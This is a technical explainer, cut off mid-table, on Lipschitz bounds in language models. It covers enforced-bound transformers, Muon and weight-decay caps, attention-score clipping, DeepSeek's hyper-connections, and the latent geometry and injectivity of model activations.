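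A lower Lipschitz constant would force the boundary to be wider. With a constant of 0.3, the same change of 0.9 would need a stretch of length at least 3. With a constant of 0.1, the smallest that still allows a total change of 1, the curve would have to be a straight line with no plateaus.

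## Does training keep language models within a Lipschitz bound?

Ordinary training doesn't keep a language model within a chosen Lipschitz bound. Researchers have enforced bounds in small models, where a tight bound reduces accuracy a lot. Developers of large models control individual parts, such as weight matrices and attention scores, mainly because training can fail when these grow too large.

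### Building a transformer with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (also titled *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*), redesigned the transformer so that a bound holds throughout training. They measure a change to a text by its root-mean-square (RMS) size at the position where it is largest. In this norm, averaging value vectors with fixed weights can't enlarge a change, so the √n growth with text length disappears.

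They replace the residual block x + φ(x) with an average. In a model with 24 residual connections, each one computes

(23/24) · x + (1/24) · φ(x).

If φ has Lipschitz constant 1, so does the block, and the bound stays at 1 at any depth. If every φ has constant 2, the bound for all 24 blocks is (25/24)²⁴, or about 2.7, compared with about 280 billion for ordinary residual connections.

Attention usually divides the dot product of a query and a key by √d, where d is their number of coordinates. Newhouse and colleagues divide by d. If d is 64 and a query and key are identical with RMS size 1, their dot product is 64, so the score is 1 instead of 8. They also multiply attention's output by 1/3, because the input affects it in three ways, through the queries, keys and values. With these changes, attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 as long as its inputs and weight matrices have size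 at most 1. But the scores then lie between −1 and 1, which makes it hard for attention to single out a token. Among 1,000 visible tokens, the best match can get at most 0.7% of the attention weight.

The model has no LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and it replaces squared ReLU with GELU divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope. To keep the activations bounded, the researchers cap every weight matrix's norm after each training step. They compared several ways of doing this:

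- Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by a number that brings its largest singular value down to the cap. With a cap of 2, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5 become 2, 0.67 and 0.33.
- A hard cap lowers only the values above the limit, which gives 2, 1 and 0.5.
- A soft cap applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to each singular value. With α = 0.1, a value of 2 becomes 1.37, while 0.5 becomes 0.499. At each step, the method chooses the smallest α that cancels the most that the training update could have added.

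The polynomials in the soft cap need only matrix multiplications, so nobody has to compute the singular values themselves.

### What the bound costs in accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues tested these models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The models have 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly on held-out internet text, and the last column gives the largest activation entry they observed.

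| Model | Norm cap on weights | Proven bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speedrun baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
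| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 gives the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 156, compared with 1 in 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as many tokens and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The table includes no models with bounds between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so it doesn't show how accurate a model with a bound of, say, 1,000 could be.

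Even a bound of 10 allows a small change in the embeddings to change one next-token score a lot. If every embedding moves by an RMS distance of at most 0.01, the next-token scores at each position move by an RMS distance of at most 0.1. But this distance averages over about 50,000 possible tokens, so the bound allows one score to move by 22 if the others don't change.

The bound becomes so large because attention's bound grows with the square of the limit on the size of its inputs, and that limit grows with depth. With a cap of 16, the two matrices in an MLP layer can enlarge a vector by a factor of up to 227, and averaging with the residual stream reduces this factor to about 10 per layer. The 11 MLP layers before the last attention layer can therefore raise the limit to more than 10¹¹, so that attention layer's bound exceeds 10²².

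Real activations stay far below these limits, which suggests that the bound is very loose, as layer-by-layer bounds usually are. The comparison with the baseline's 148,480 is less informative because the baseline squares its ReLU outputs, so an input of only 385 can produce an entry that large.

The calculation needs two corrections. The formula for an MLP layer divides by 1.1289 even though the rescaled GELU already has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which makes the stated bound slightly too small. Spectral normalization also left weight norms about 10% above their caps, so a bound calculated from the caps instead of the actual weights would be too small. Neither correction changes the overall result.

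The constraints did make training more stable. With a cap on the weights, the model trained successfully without layer normalization or the usual controls on attention scores, whereas training diverged when the same architecture had no cap.

### Smaller models and image classifiers

A small bound hurts performance much less on an easier task. Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. It reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline with twice as many layers. The baseline used a different optimizer and may have been poorly tuned, so the comparison doesn't show that the bound helped. The lowest loss in their search, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of about 6.

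They also tested whether a smaller bound goes with more robustness, using two image classifiers with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of unmodified images correctly. When they altered 2,000 test images to fool the classifiers, the accuracy of the one with the smaller bound fell more slowly as the alterations grew.

The bounds alone wouldn't establish this, because rescaling a classifier's output scores changes its bound without changing its answers. Accuracy on altered images is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. But the two classifiers were also trained with different optimizers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bound from that of the optimizer.

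### LipsFormer limits the model only at the start

Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer, an image model, to train stably. Its CenterNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates but doesn't divide by their standard deviation, so it avoids LayerNorm's steep slope near zero variance. Its attention scales queries, keys and values to roughly unit length. Each φ starts with a small multiplier, such as 0.1 or 0.2, and each weight matrix starts with spectral norm 1.

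These weights can grow during training, so the designers guarantee a bound only at initialization. They argue that training is most fragile at that point, and their image models trained without warmup, the usual initial period of small steps. A version based on the Swin vision transformer reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark.

Newhouse and colleagues adapted LipsFormer to text with 145 million parameters and trained it on 0.7 billion tokens. It reached 30.1% accuracy, with a Lipschitz bound of about 10¹³⁰ after training. Their soft-capped model had higher accuracy and a smaller bound. But LipsFormer kept some settings from image training, including one that randomly skips half the residual connections at each step, which may be a poor choice for such a short run.

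The figure of 10¹³⁰ is also too low for long texts. Newhouse and colleagues set N in the attention formula to 128, the number of coordinates in a head, but Qi and colleagues define N as the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 10¹⁵⁰. The official LipsFormer code sets the small constant ε to 0, and the formula then gives no finite bound.

### Muon and weight decay

In some large models, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, caps the weight matrices as a side effect. Muon averages recent gradients of a weight matrix, then sets all the average's singular values to approximately 1. After multiplication by the learning rate η, the update has a spectral norm of approximately η, regardless of how large the gradients were.

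Developers usually combine this with weight decay, which shrinks the matrix by a factor of 1 − λη at each step. If the matrix has spectral norm w, its norm after one step is at most w(1 − λη) + η. The two effects balance when

w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives w = 1/λ.

If the norm is below 1/λ, a step can't push it past 1/λ. When the norm starts above 1/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − λη. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, for example, the cap is 10, and any initial excess at least halves about every 6,900 steps.

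Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that the weights approach this region exponentially fast and never leave it once inside. They also show that Muon with weight decay minimizes the loss over matrices with spectral norm at most 1/λ. *LionMuon* (2026) presents each step as a move towards a matrix on the region's boundary. The new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and that matrix, and a weighted average of two matrices in the region, including its boundary, is also in the region.

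The cap in a real model is often much larger than 1/λ, because a common version of Muon multiplies each update by 0.2√max(m, n), where m and n are the dimensions of the matrix (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026, *Muown*). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and λ = 0.1, this raises the cap from 10 to 128. If the MLP's hidden layer has 16,384 neurons, each of its two matrices has a cap of 256, and the product of the two caps is about 65,000. The approximate method for setting the singular values to 1 can also overshoot, which raises the cap in proportion.

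The weights probably stay well below the cap, because reaching it requires every update to stretch the same direction. If each update is instead perpendicular to the current weights, with the matrix treated as one long vector, the squared length of the update adds to the squared length of the weights. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the weights then settle at about 1/140 of the length at which updates in a constant direction would balance the decay.

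In this case the settled length also falls with the learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that, with constant weight decay, the typical size of a weight fell by about 60% from its peak during training. The paper also notes that multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves the loss unchanged when a normalization layer directly follows the matrix. The spectral norm of such a matrix therefore does not indicate how sensitive the model is.

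### Weights grow under Muon without decay

Without weight decay, nothing in Muon's update rule stops a matrix from growing. *MuonGS* (2026) gives an example in which the loss always falls when the weights move further in one direction. The gradient shrinks as the loss falls, but Muon rescales every update to the same size. With a learning rate of η = 0.001, the spectral norm grows by 100 in 100,000 steps. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, it would level off at 10.

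Lion and colleagues observed the spectral norm drift upward in a 500-million-parameter language model. To find the source, they wrote the squared spectral norm as the squared length of the longest row times an alignment factor, which measures how much the rows point in similar directions. For example, a matrix with two rows of length 1 has spectral norm 1 if the rows are perpendicular and √2 if they are identical. The row lengths rose with the spectral norm, but the alignment factor levelled off early in training. When the researchers fixed the row lengths at their initial values, the systematic growth disappeared.

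Their optimizer, Muown, trains the row lengths separately. It avoids the drift without weight decay, but it sets no fixed limit on the lengths, so it provides no bound. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model it reached a perplexity of 9.57, compared with 9.82 for the best run with ordinary Muon. (Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives the correct token, so lower is better.)

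Their other runs show that training can fail despite the cap from weight decay. At the highest learning rate for the 1-billion-parameter model, Muon with λ = 0.1 ended with a perplexity of 44.9, compared with 12.3 at lower rates. Without decay, it ended at 110. A 2.7-billion-parameter model diverged with and without decay at a learning rate where Muown worked well.

### Limits on attention scores

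Attention scores can keep growing during training. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes a steady, often nearly linear rise in the largest score, which concentrates attention on too few tokens and causes sudden jumps in the gradients. Developers have several ways to prevent this.

Query-key normalization rescales each query and key before the model takes their dot product. If both have 64 coordinates with an RMS size of 1, the attention score lies between −8 and 8 after the usual division by √64, though learned gains can widen this range. Google's Gemma 3 uses RMSNorm for this step.

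Soft-capping replaces a score s with c · tanh(s/c). With c = 30, a score of 10 becomes 9.6 and a score of 100 becomes 29.9. The function barely changes small scores and keeps every score between −30 and 30. The NanoGPT speedrun baseline uses a similar cap on its next-token scores, along with query-key normalization in attention.

Limiting attention scores doesn't limit how fast they change. In Kim and colleagues' example with tokens 0, R and −R, every score at the first position is 0. Soft-capping has slope 1 at 0, so soft-capped attention still has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Query-key normalization doesn't provide one either, because the value vectors can still be arbitrarily large. If the model normalizes attention's inputs, the constant is finite with or without either technique.

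Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, changes the weights instead. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) combine Muon with QK-Clip and call the result MuonClip. When a head's largest score exceeds 100, QK-Clip scales down that head's query and key weights. If the largest score is 200, multiplying both sets of weights by 0.71 halves the score. *Kimi K2* reports that the trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss.

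QK-Clip reacts to scores that occur during training, so another text could still produce a larger one. A model can also work well with scores far above 100. *MUON-RT* (2026) measured the largest score in each head of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 24 prompts and found values up to about 4,800, with between 26 and 28 heads exceeding 100. These heads send most of their attention to a fixed token by design, so clipping them at 100 would interfere with normal behaviour.

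*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compared clipping with query-key normalization in low-precision training, where large scores can make attention collapse. In four runs, the researchers switched on a clip with a nominal limit of 30 once a monitored statistic exceeded 30. None collapsed, and at the point of comparison their losses were within 0.007 of those with query-key normalization. A limit that acts only when needed can therefore stabilize training as well as one built into the model.

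### Hyper-connections and DeepSeek's mixing matrices

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, constrains the residual connections. Its models use hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with n parallel streams. At each layer, one matrix mixes the streams, and the attention or MLP layer then adds its output:

x_next = H · x + Pᵀ · F(Q · x).

Here x has one row for each stream, H is the n × n mixing matrix, Q combines the streams into one input for the layer F, and P distributes the output across the streams. If every H stretched the same direction by 10%, 60 layers would stretch it by a factor of about 300. *mHC* (Xie et al., 2025) introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections to prevent this. An ordinary residual connection carries the stream forward unchanged, and *mHC* attributes the severe instability of unconstrained hyper-connections to the loss of this property.

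The constraint makes H doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Any such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams and so have spectral norm 1. The norm of H is therefore at most 1, and exactly 1 because H leaves identical streams unchanged. As *TBP-mHC* (2026) notes, a product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the bound holds for any number of layers.

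However, such a matrix can shrink the differences between streams. With two streams and H = [[0.7, 0.3], [0.3, 0.7]], each layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.4. After ten layers, the mixing alone would reduce the difference to about 0.01% of its original size. *oHC* (2026) instead proposes rotation matrices, which preserve all lengths.

In practice the constraint holds only approximately. DeepSeek's method alternately rescales the rows and columns 20 times, which leaves small errors, and *mHC-lite* warns that these can build up with depth. If each layer stretched a direction by 1% too much, 60 layers would stretch it by a factor of 1.8.

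The residual path can also be more sensitive than the norm of H suggests, because the model computes H from the streams. A spectral norm of 1 would guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the residual path only if H were fixed, but a change in the input can alter both H and the streams it mixes. If a small input change turns H from the identity into a matrix that swaps two streams, the output moves by an amount that depends on how different the streams are, however small the input change was. The constraint also does not apply to the attention and MLP layers, as the forward-pass formula in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) shows.

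### Which released models use these limits

The table lists released models from 2025 and 2026 whose use of these techniques is documented. It isn't a complete survey.

| Model | Technique | What it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | Query-key normalization | Length of queries and keys, apart from learned gains |
| Kimi K2 | MuonClip | Size of each Muon update, and attention scores seen in training |
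| DeepSeek-V4 | Muon | Size of each Muon update |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | Spectral norm of the mixing matrices, approximately |

Muon limits each update to the weights, but this caps the weights only when combined with weight decay. The cap covers only the matrices that Muon trains. DeepSeek-V4 uses another optimizer, AdamW, for the embeddings, the final scoring matrix and the normalization gains.

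The developers say they use these techniques to stabilize training. In the V4 model card, DeepSeek says that its hyper-connections make signal propagation more stable and that Muon speeds up convergence and makes training more stable. Bai and colleagues introduced QK-Clip to address training instability. Neither team claims that these techniques guarantee how the finished model responds to changes in a prompt.

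No developer appears to have published a Lipschitz bound for a whole released language model. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 may have no finite bound, because they are mixture-of-experts models, whose outputs can jump if their routers use the common top-k design. Someone could calculate a finite bound for a dense model such as Gemma 3 from its weights, but current methods would probably give a bound too large to be useful.

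## Does a bounded map produce a smooth latent geometry?

A Lipschitz bound doesn't make a model's latent geometry smooth. Latent geometry means the distances, directions and shapes that activations form across many inputs. A map with Lipschitz bound K sends an input path of length L to an unbroken output path of length at most KL, but the output path can still shrink to a point, fold back on itself or turn a sharp corner.

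### What the bound leaves open

Each map in the table takes a number t to a point on a line or in a plane. In the fourth row, t lies between −1 and 1.

| Map | Lipschitz constant | Co-Lipschitz constant | What happens to the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | It collapses to a point |
| \|t\| | 1 | 0 | It folds in half |
| (t, \|t\|) | 1.41 | 1 | It gets a corner |
| (t², t³) | 3.61 | 0 | It gets a cusp, a sharp point where the curve turns back |
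| (t, 0.01 sin 100t) | 1.41 | 1 | It gets fine ripples |

A co-Lipschitz constant above zero rules out the collapse and the fold but not corners, as the third row shows. Differentiability alone doesn't rule out sharp points either. The map t ↦ (t², t³) has derivatives of every order, but its velocity falls to zero at t = 0 and then reverses direction, which gives the curve a sharp point there.

If a map of a line has a continuous derivative and a co-Lipschitz constant c above zero, the resulting curve has no corners. The image point never stops as the input moves along the line, so its direction changes continuously. How tightly the curve can bend depends on how fast the derivative changes. If M is a Lipschitz bound for the derivative, the curve's radius of curvature is at least c²/M. For the rippled line, c is 1 and M is 100, so the radius can be as small as 0.01, although the map's own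 Lipschitz constant is only 1.41.

The inputs also have to vary continuously, and words don't. A smooth curve can run through any finite set of distinct points, so one through the activations for the seven days of the week means little by itself. It means more if the days come in calendar order along the curve, and if points between two days make the model behave as if the answer lay between them.

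### Shapes that researchers have found

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes an experiment in which the input does vary continuously. The researchers trained an image model to predict the next frame of a simulated car in a valley from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. The activations for images of the car at different positions formed a string, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved an activation along it, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. Moving the activation in a straight line instead produced garbled images. Where the line crossed another part of the string, the car jumped to the position for that part.

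The essay also collects results from other groups. In language models, numbers, weekdays and months form loops, and years in history form a smooth curve. The count of characters in a line of text, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2025, also forms a smooth curve. A model needs this count to start a new line at the right point. In image models, colours lie on smooth surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness.

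Goodfire attributes such shapes to the training data. Neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts, so giving them similar activations can help a model predict text. This explanation doesn't rely on a Lipschitz bound. At least one of the loops also seems to be used in calculation. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes an addition module inside Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

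### Moving around the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested several of these shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded an activation at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer to get one point per day, then fitted a smooth curve through these points. They fitted a second curve to the model's probabilities for the possible answers. The days and the months each formed a loop in calendar order on both curves. Letters of the alphabet and people's ages formed open curves.

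The researchers then compared distances between pairs of answers. The table shows how strongly two kinds of activation distance correlate with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line activation distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, apart from scale. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. If two curves pass through the same items in the same order at roughly even spacing, the distance along each is roughly proportional to the number of steps between items. The correlation is then close to 1 even if one curve is a straight line and the other a spiral.

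Moving the activations is a better test. For every pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points on a path from one answer's average activation to the other's. Along the curve, probability passed steadily from each day to the next. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the output follow the output curve, and the activations they found traced the bend of the activation curve.

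The jumps don't by themselves show that the model can't handle activations inside the loop. Suppose the final scores depended linearly on the activation, and a day scored 10 when it was the answer, 6 when it was one day away, 2 when it was two days away and 0 when it was three days away. Halfway along a straight line from Tuesday to Friday, Tuesday and Friday would each score 5, and Wednesday and Thursday would each score 4. Neither Wednesday nor Thursday would score highest anywhere on the line. The highest score would also have fallen from 10 to 5, leaving more probability for unrelated tokens. A linear readout from a curved arrangement is therefore enough to produce both effects. The real readout may be close to linear, since only four layers remain after layer 28.

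### Beliefs about a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, also from Goodfire, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied quantities that can take many closely spaced values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. This model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly show the distribution it predicts, which the paper calls the model's belief. After about 100 numbers, the prediction came close to the true distribution.

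They recorded activations for nine means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500. Each set formed a smooth-looking curve, and the two curves were perpendicular. Linear classifiers could tell the nine means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, as one would expect if the curve bends.

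The researchers raised the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average last-layer activations for 300 and 700, but the standard deviation rose well above 100. It stayed much closer to 100 when they moved the activation along the curve instead.

It's less obvious than it seems why the straight line fails. Only normalization and the scoring matrix follow the last layer. If the scores depended linearly on the activation, the halfway score for a number n would be the average of the scores at the two ends:

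½ · [−(n − 300)²/2σ² − (n − 700)²/2σ²] = −(n − 500)²/2σ² + constant.

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation σ, so the straight line would work perfectly. Normalization would narrow the distribution if anything, because it scales up the halfway vector, which is usually shorter than those at the ends. The widening probably means the model's probabilities don't have an exactly normal shape. They may fall off too slowly far from the mean.

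The model can also leave the curve for a standard deviation of 100 naturally, without steering, when it moves from one belief to another. In another experiment, the mean of the list switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value.

### Irregular neighbourhoods in the vocabulary

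Weekdays and means are a few well-ordered concepts, but Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the embeddings of entire vocabularies in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. A Lipschitz bound on the layers doesn't constrain the shape of an embedding table, because the table isn't a function of a continuous input.

Robinson and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the embeddings near a token look like a sample from a smooth surface that doesn't bend too sharply. On a flat d-dimensional surface with evenly spread tokens, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of tokens inside it by 2ᵈ, so a plot of the logarithm of this number against the logarithm of the radius is a straight line with slope d. They reject the hypothesis for a token if the slope changes significantly at the 0.001 level.

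A second, more lenient null hypothesis allows what they call a fiber bundle, such as a narrow strip. The strip looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away, so the slope can fall as the radius grows. They reject this hypothesis only if the slope rises.

| Model | Tokens | Rejected as a smooth surface | Share | Rejected as a fiber bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
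| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 19 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 |

These shares are close to the 0.1% that a well-calibrated test at this level would reject by chance if every neighbourhood were regular. The counts are therefore weak evidence unless the p-values are corrected for the number of tokens tested. Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-values are, but don't explain how. The low counts in the last column may mean that the p-values are either corrected or conservative.

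The smallest p-values are more convincing because they stay below 0.01 in all four models even after a standard, cautious correction that multiplies them by the number of tokens. So each model probably has at least one irregular token, but the evidence for several dozen is weaker. An irregular token may lie where the surface bends very sharply or where no smooth surface fits. Some of the tokens, such as "affect" in GPT-2 and "monitor" in Mistral, have several meanings or grammatical roles, and Robinson and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the irregularity.

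They also argue that the embeddings can't form a single manifold because the estimated dimension varies between tokens. At small radii in GPT-2, a quarter of the estimates were 20 or lower and a quarter were 531 or higher. But a vocabulary has too few tokens for reliable estimates of such high dimensions. In 531 dimensions, a ball containing one token would need a radius only about 2% larger to contain all 50,257.

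Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to get less stable responses, but they leave the experiment to future work. They prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities persist in the output of a generic transformer. Irregularities can be hard to remove because a map with a Lipschitz bound and a positive co-Lipschitz constant sends three curves that meet at a point to three curves that also meet at a point. To remove the junction, a map must merge distinct inputs or be discontinuous.

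### The latent semantic manifold

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) suggests that the layers create a smooth shape that the embeddings lack. The paper assumes that at each layer, the activations from all possible texts lie on one smooth, connected surface with far fewer dimensions than the activation space. At the last layer, this surface divides into regions by which token scores highest. The margin at a point is the gap between the two highest token scores.

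Mabrok proves that for small ε, the share of the surface with a margin below ε is proportional to ε. The proof also assumes that the boundaries between regions consist of finitely many smooth pieces with limited curvature, and that near a boundary the margin has a slope of at least some fixed λ. The paper gives the constant of proportionality as the boundary's area divided by λ. This formula treats the slope as exactly λ everywhere and counts only one side of each boundary, but correcting it changes only the constant, not the proportionality.

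To test the theorem, Mabrok ran Wikipedia text through six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the share of token positions with a margin below each ε. If that share grows in proportion to ε, a log-log plot of the two has a slope of 1. The measured slopes were between 0.87 and 1.12.

These results agree with the theorem but hardly test the assumption of a smooth surface, because random vectors that fill the whole activation space would normally give the same slope. The share of margins below ε is proportional to ε whenever the density of margins is roughly constant near zero.

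The measured dimensions also conflict with part of the theory. Mabrok treats each layer as a smooth map, with a smooth inverse, from one layer's surface to the next, and such a map can't change a surface's dimension. But the dimension estimated by one method in the small GPT-2 rose to about 23, then fell to 11 at the last layer. Mabrok accepts that smoothness may fail in places, for example where context switches a word from one meaning to another.

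### Why different texts can have almost the same activation

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. In 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers that generate text almost surely have this property, if we take the output to be the final activation at the last token. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer. The argument goes as follows:

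1. Take two different texts, and treat the difference between their activations as a function of the model's weights.
2. If the model's parts are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, this function is analytic too. It is then either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with volume zero. In the same way, a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has only finitely many roots.
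3. Some choice of weights separates the two texts, so the function isn't zero everywhere.
4. With a limit on text length, there are finitely many pairs of texts, so the weights that merge any pair also have total volume zero.
5. Random initial weights almost surely avoid this set, and so do the weights after any number of ordinary training steps.

GELU, softmax and LayerNorm with ε above 0 are analytic. ReLU and top-k expert routing aren't. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic.

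Injectivity rules out a distance of exactly zero but sets no minimum distance. Suppose the activations of two texts differ by exactly w, where w is one of the model's weights. The activations are distinct unless w is 0, but if w is 10⁻³⁰, no practical method could tell them apart.

Some texts must in fact lie very close together. Suppose that N activations with 4,096 coordinates all lie in a ball of radius R and are at least s apart. Balls of radius s/2 around them don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + s/2. Comparing volumes gives

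N ≤ (1 + 2R/s)⁴⁰⁹⁶, so s ≤ 2R / (N^(1/4096) − 1).

A vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. However the model is trained, at least two of these texts have representations within 0.15R of each other, and for texts of 10,000 tokens, at least two are within 7 × 10⁻¹² R.

Rounding then forces some different texts to have exactly the same vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸, fewer than the number of texts with 4,200 tokens. The continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues implies that long texts that differ in only one token, and not the last one, should be among the pairs with close vectors.

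### Separation in LLaMA-3 and Qwen

Ordinary texts can still have distinct activations. Von Strauss recorded the last-token activations of up to 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. At the models' normal 16-bit precision, no two texts had the same activation at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairs of activations less than 0.01 apart appeared only in the early layers.

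von Strauss also estimated two quantities and divided both by the average length of the activations. The separation margin is the distance from a text's activation to its nearest neighbour. The co-Lipschitz estimate is the distance between two texts' activations divided by the number of positions at which their tokens differ, for 50,000 random pairs of equal length. In each case, von Strauss reports the value that only 1% of the sample falls below. LLaMA models typically had larger values than Qwen models at comparable depths. In a small GPT-2 trained from scratch, the margin stayed near 0.2 and the co-Lipschitz estimate near 0.002 throughout training.

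Neither value is a guaranteed lower limit, because the true constants depend on the closest pair among all possible texts, and these estimates exclude even the closest 1% of the sample. We can also infer little about small edits from the co-Lipschitz estimate, because two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at nearly every position. The estimate is therefore roughly the distance between their activations divided by 512. If that distance equals the average length of an activation, the estimate is 0.002.

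The estimates fell as texts got longer, which von Strauss interprets to mean that models contract distances more in long contexts. But most of this fall could come from dividing by a larger number of changed tokens. The separation margin, which involves no such division, was fairly stable. Comparing texts that differ in just one token would show whether long contexts make a model less sensitive to an edit.

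To test how coarsely activations can be rounded before different texts share the same one, von Strauss ran the model normally and then rounded its activations to fewer bits. If the two closest activations are m apart, rounding can't merge any pair as long as it moves each activation by less than m/2. With 4,096 coordinates and a rounding step of δ, an activation moves by at most 64 · δ/2, so any step smaller than m/64 keeps all the activations distinct. Rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits gave 1,713 pairs of texts identical activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

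The 4-bit rounding was especially coarse because the largest coordinate in each layer set the step for all the others. The step is 2/15 of that coordinate. If the largest coordinate is 100, the step is about 13, and every coordinate between −6 and 6 becomes zero. Two texts whose activations differ only in those smaller coordinates then have identical rounded activations, even if the differences were large enough for the model to tell the texts apart. A separate step for each coordinate would preserve more of these differences.

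## What does smoothness do to a model's flexibility?

A smooth model treats an unfamiliar input much like similar inputs it has already learned, which helps it handle new cases. Smoothness also limits how differently the model can respond to two similar inputs. People use "flexibility" for both the ability to handle new cases and the ability to respond differently to similar inputs, so smoothness can make a model more flexible in the first sense and less flexible in the second.

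How much smoothness helps on new inputs depends on the task. Suppose a model gives exactly the right output at a known input, and a new input is a distance r away. If the model's output changes by at most K per unit of distance and the right output changes by at most M, the error at the new input is at most (K + M)r. With K = M = 2 and r = 0.1, the error is at most 0.4. If the right output changes abruptly, as when someone inserts "not" into a film review, M is very large and the bound is too loose to be useful.

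### The smallest constant a task allows

If two inputs lie δ apart and their outputs must differ by at least m, the definition of a Lipschitz bound gives m ≤ Kδ, so

K ≥ m/δ.

Suppose two prompts have embeddings 0.5 apart and must produce next-token scores (logits) that are 10 apart. The model's Lipschitz constant must then be at least 20. More parameters or more training can't lower this minimum unless training moves the embeddings further apart. A deep network can spread the increase in distance over its layers, so that each layer adds only a little.

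For outputs that are single numbers, these pairwise limits are the only ones. Given inputs x₁, x₂, … with required outputs y₁, y₂, …, the function

f(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + K · ‖x − xᵢ‖)

has Lipschitz bound K and passes through every required point as long as no pair needs a larger constant. The function is the lower edge of a set of cones, one standing on each point.

A model with a bound below m/δ can still answer correctly. Suppose two prompts 0.5 apart need opposite answers, "yes" and "no", and the output is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The table shows the best a model can do if it does equally well on both prompts.

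| Lipschitz bound on the lead | Largest possible leads | Probability of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
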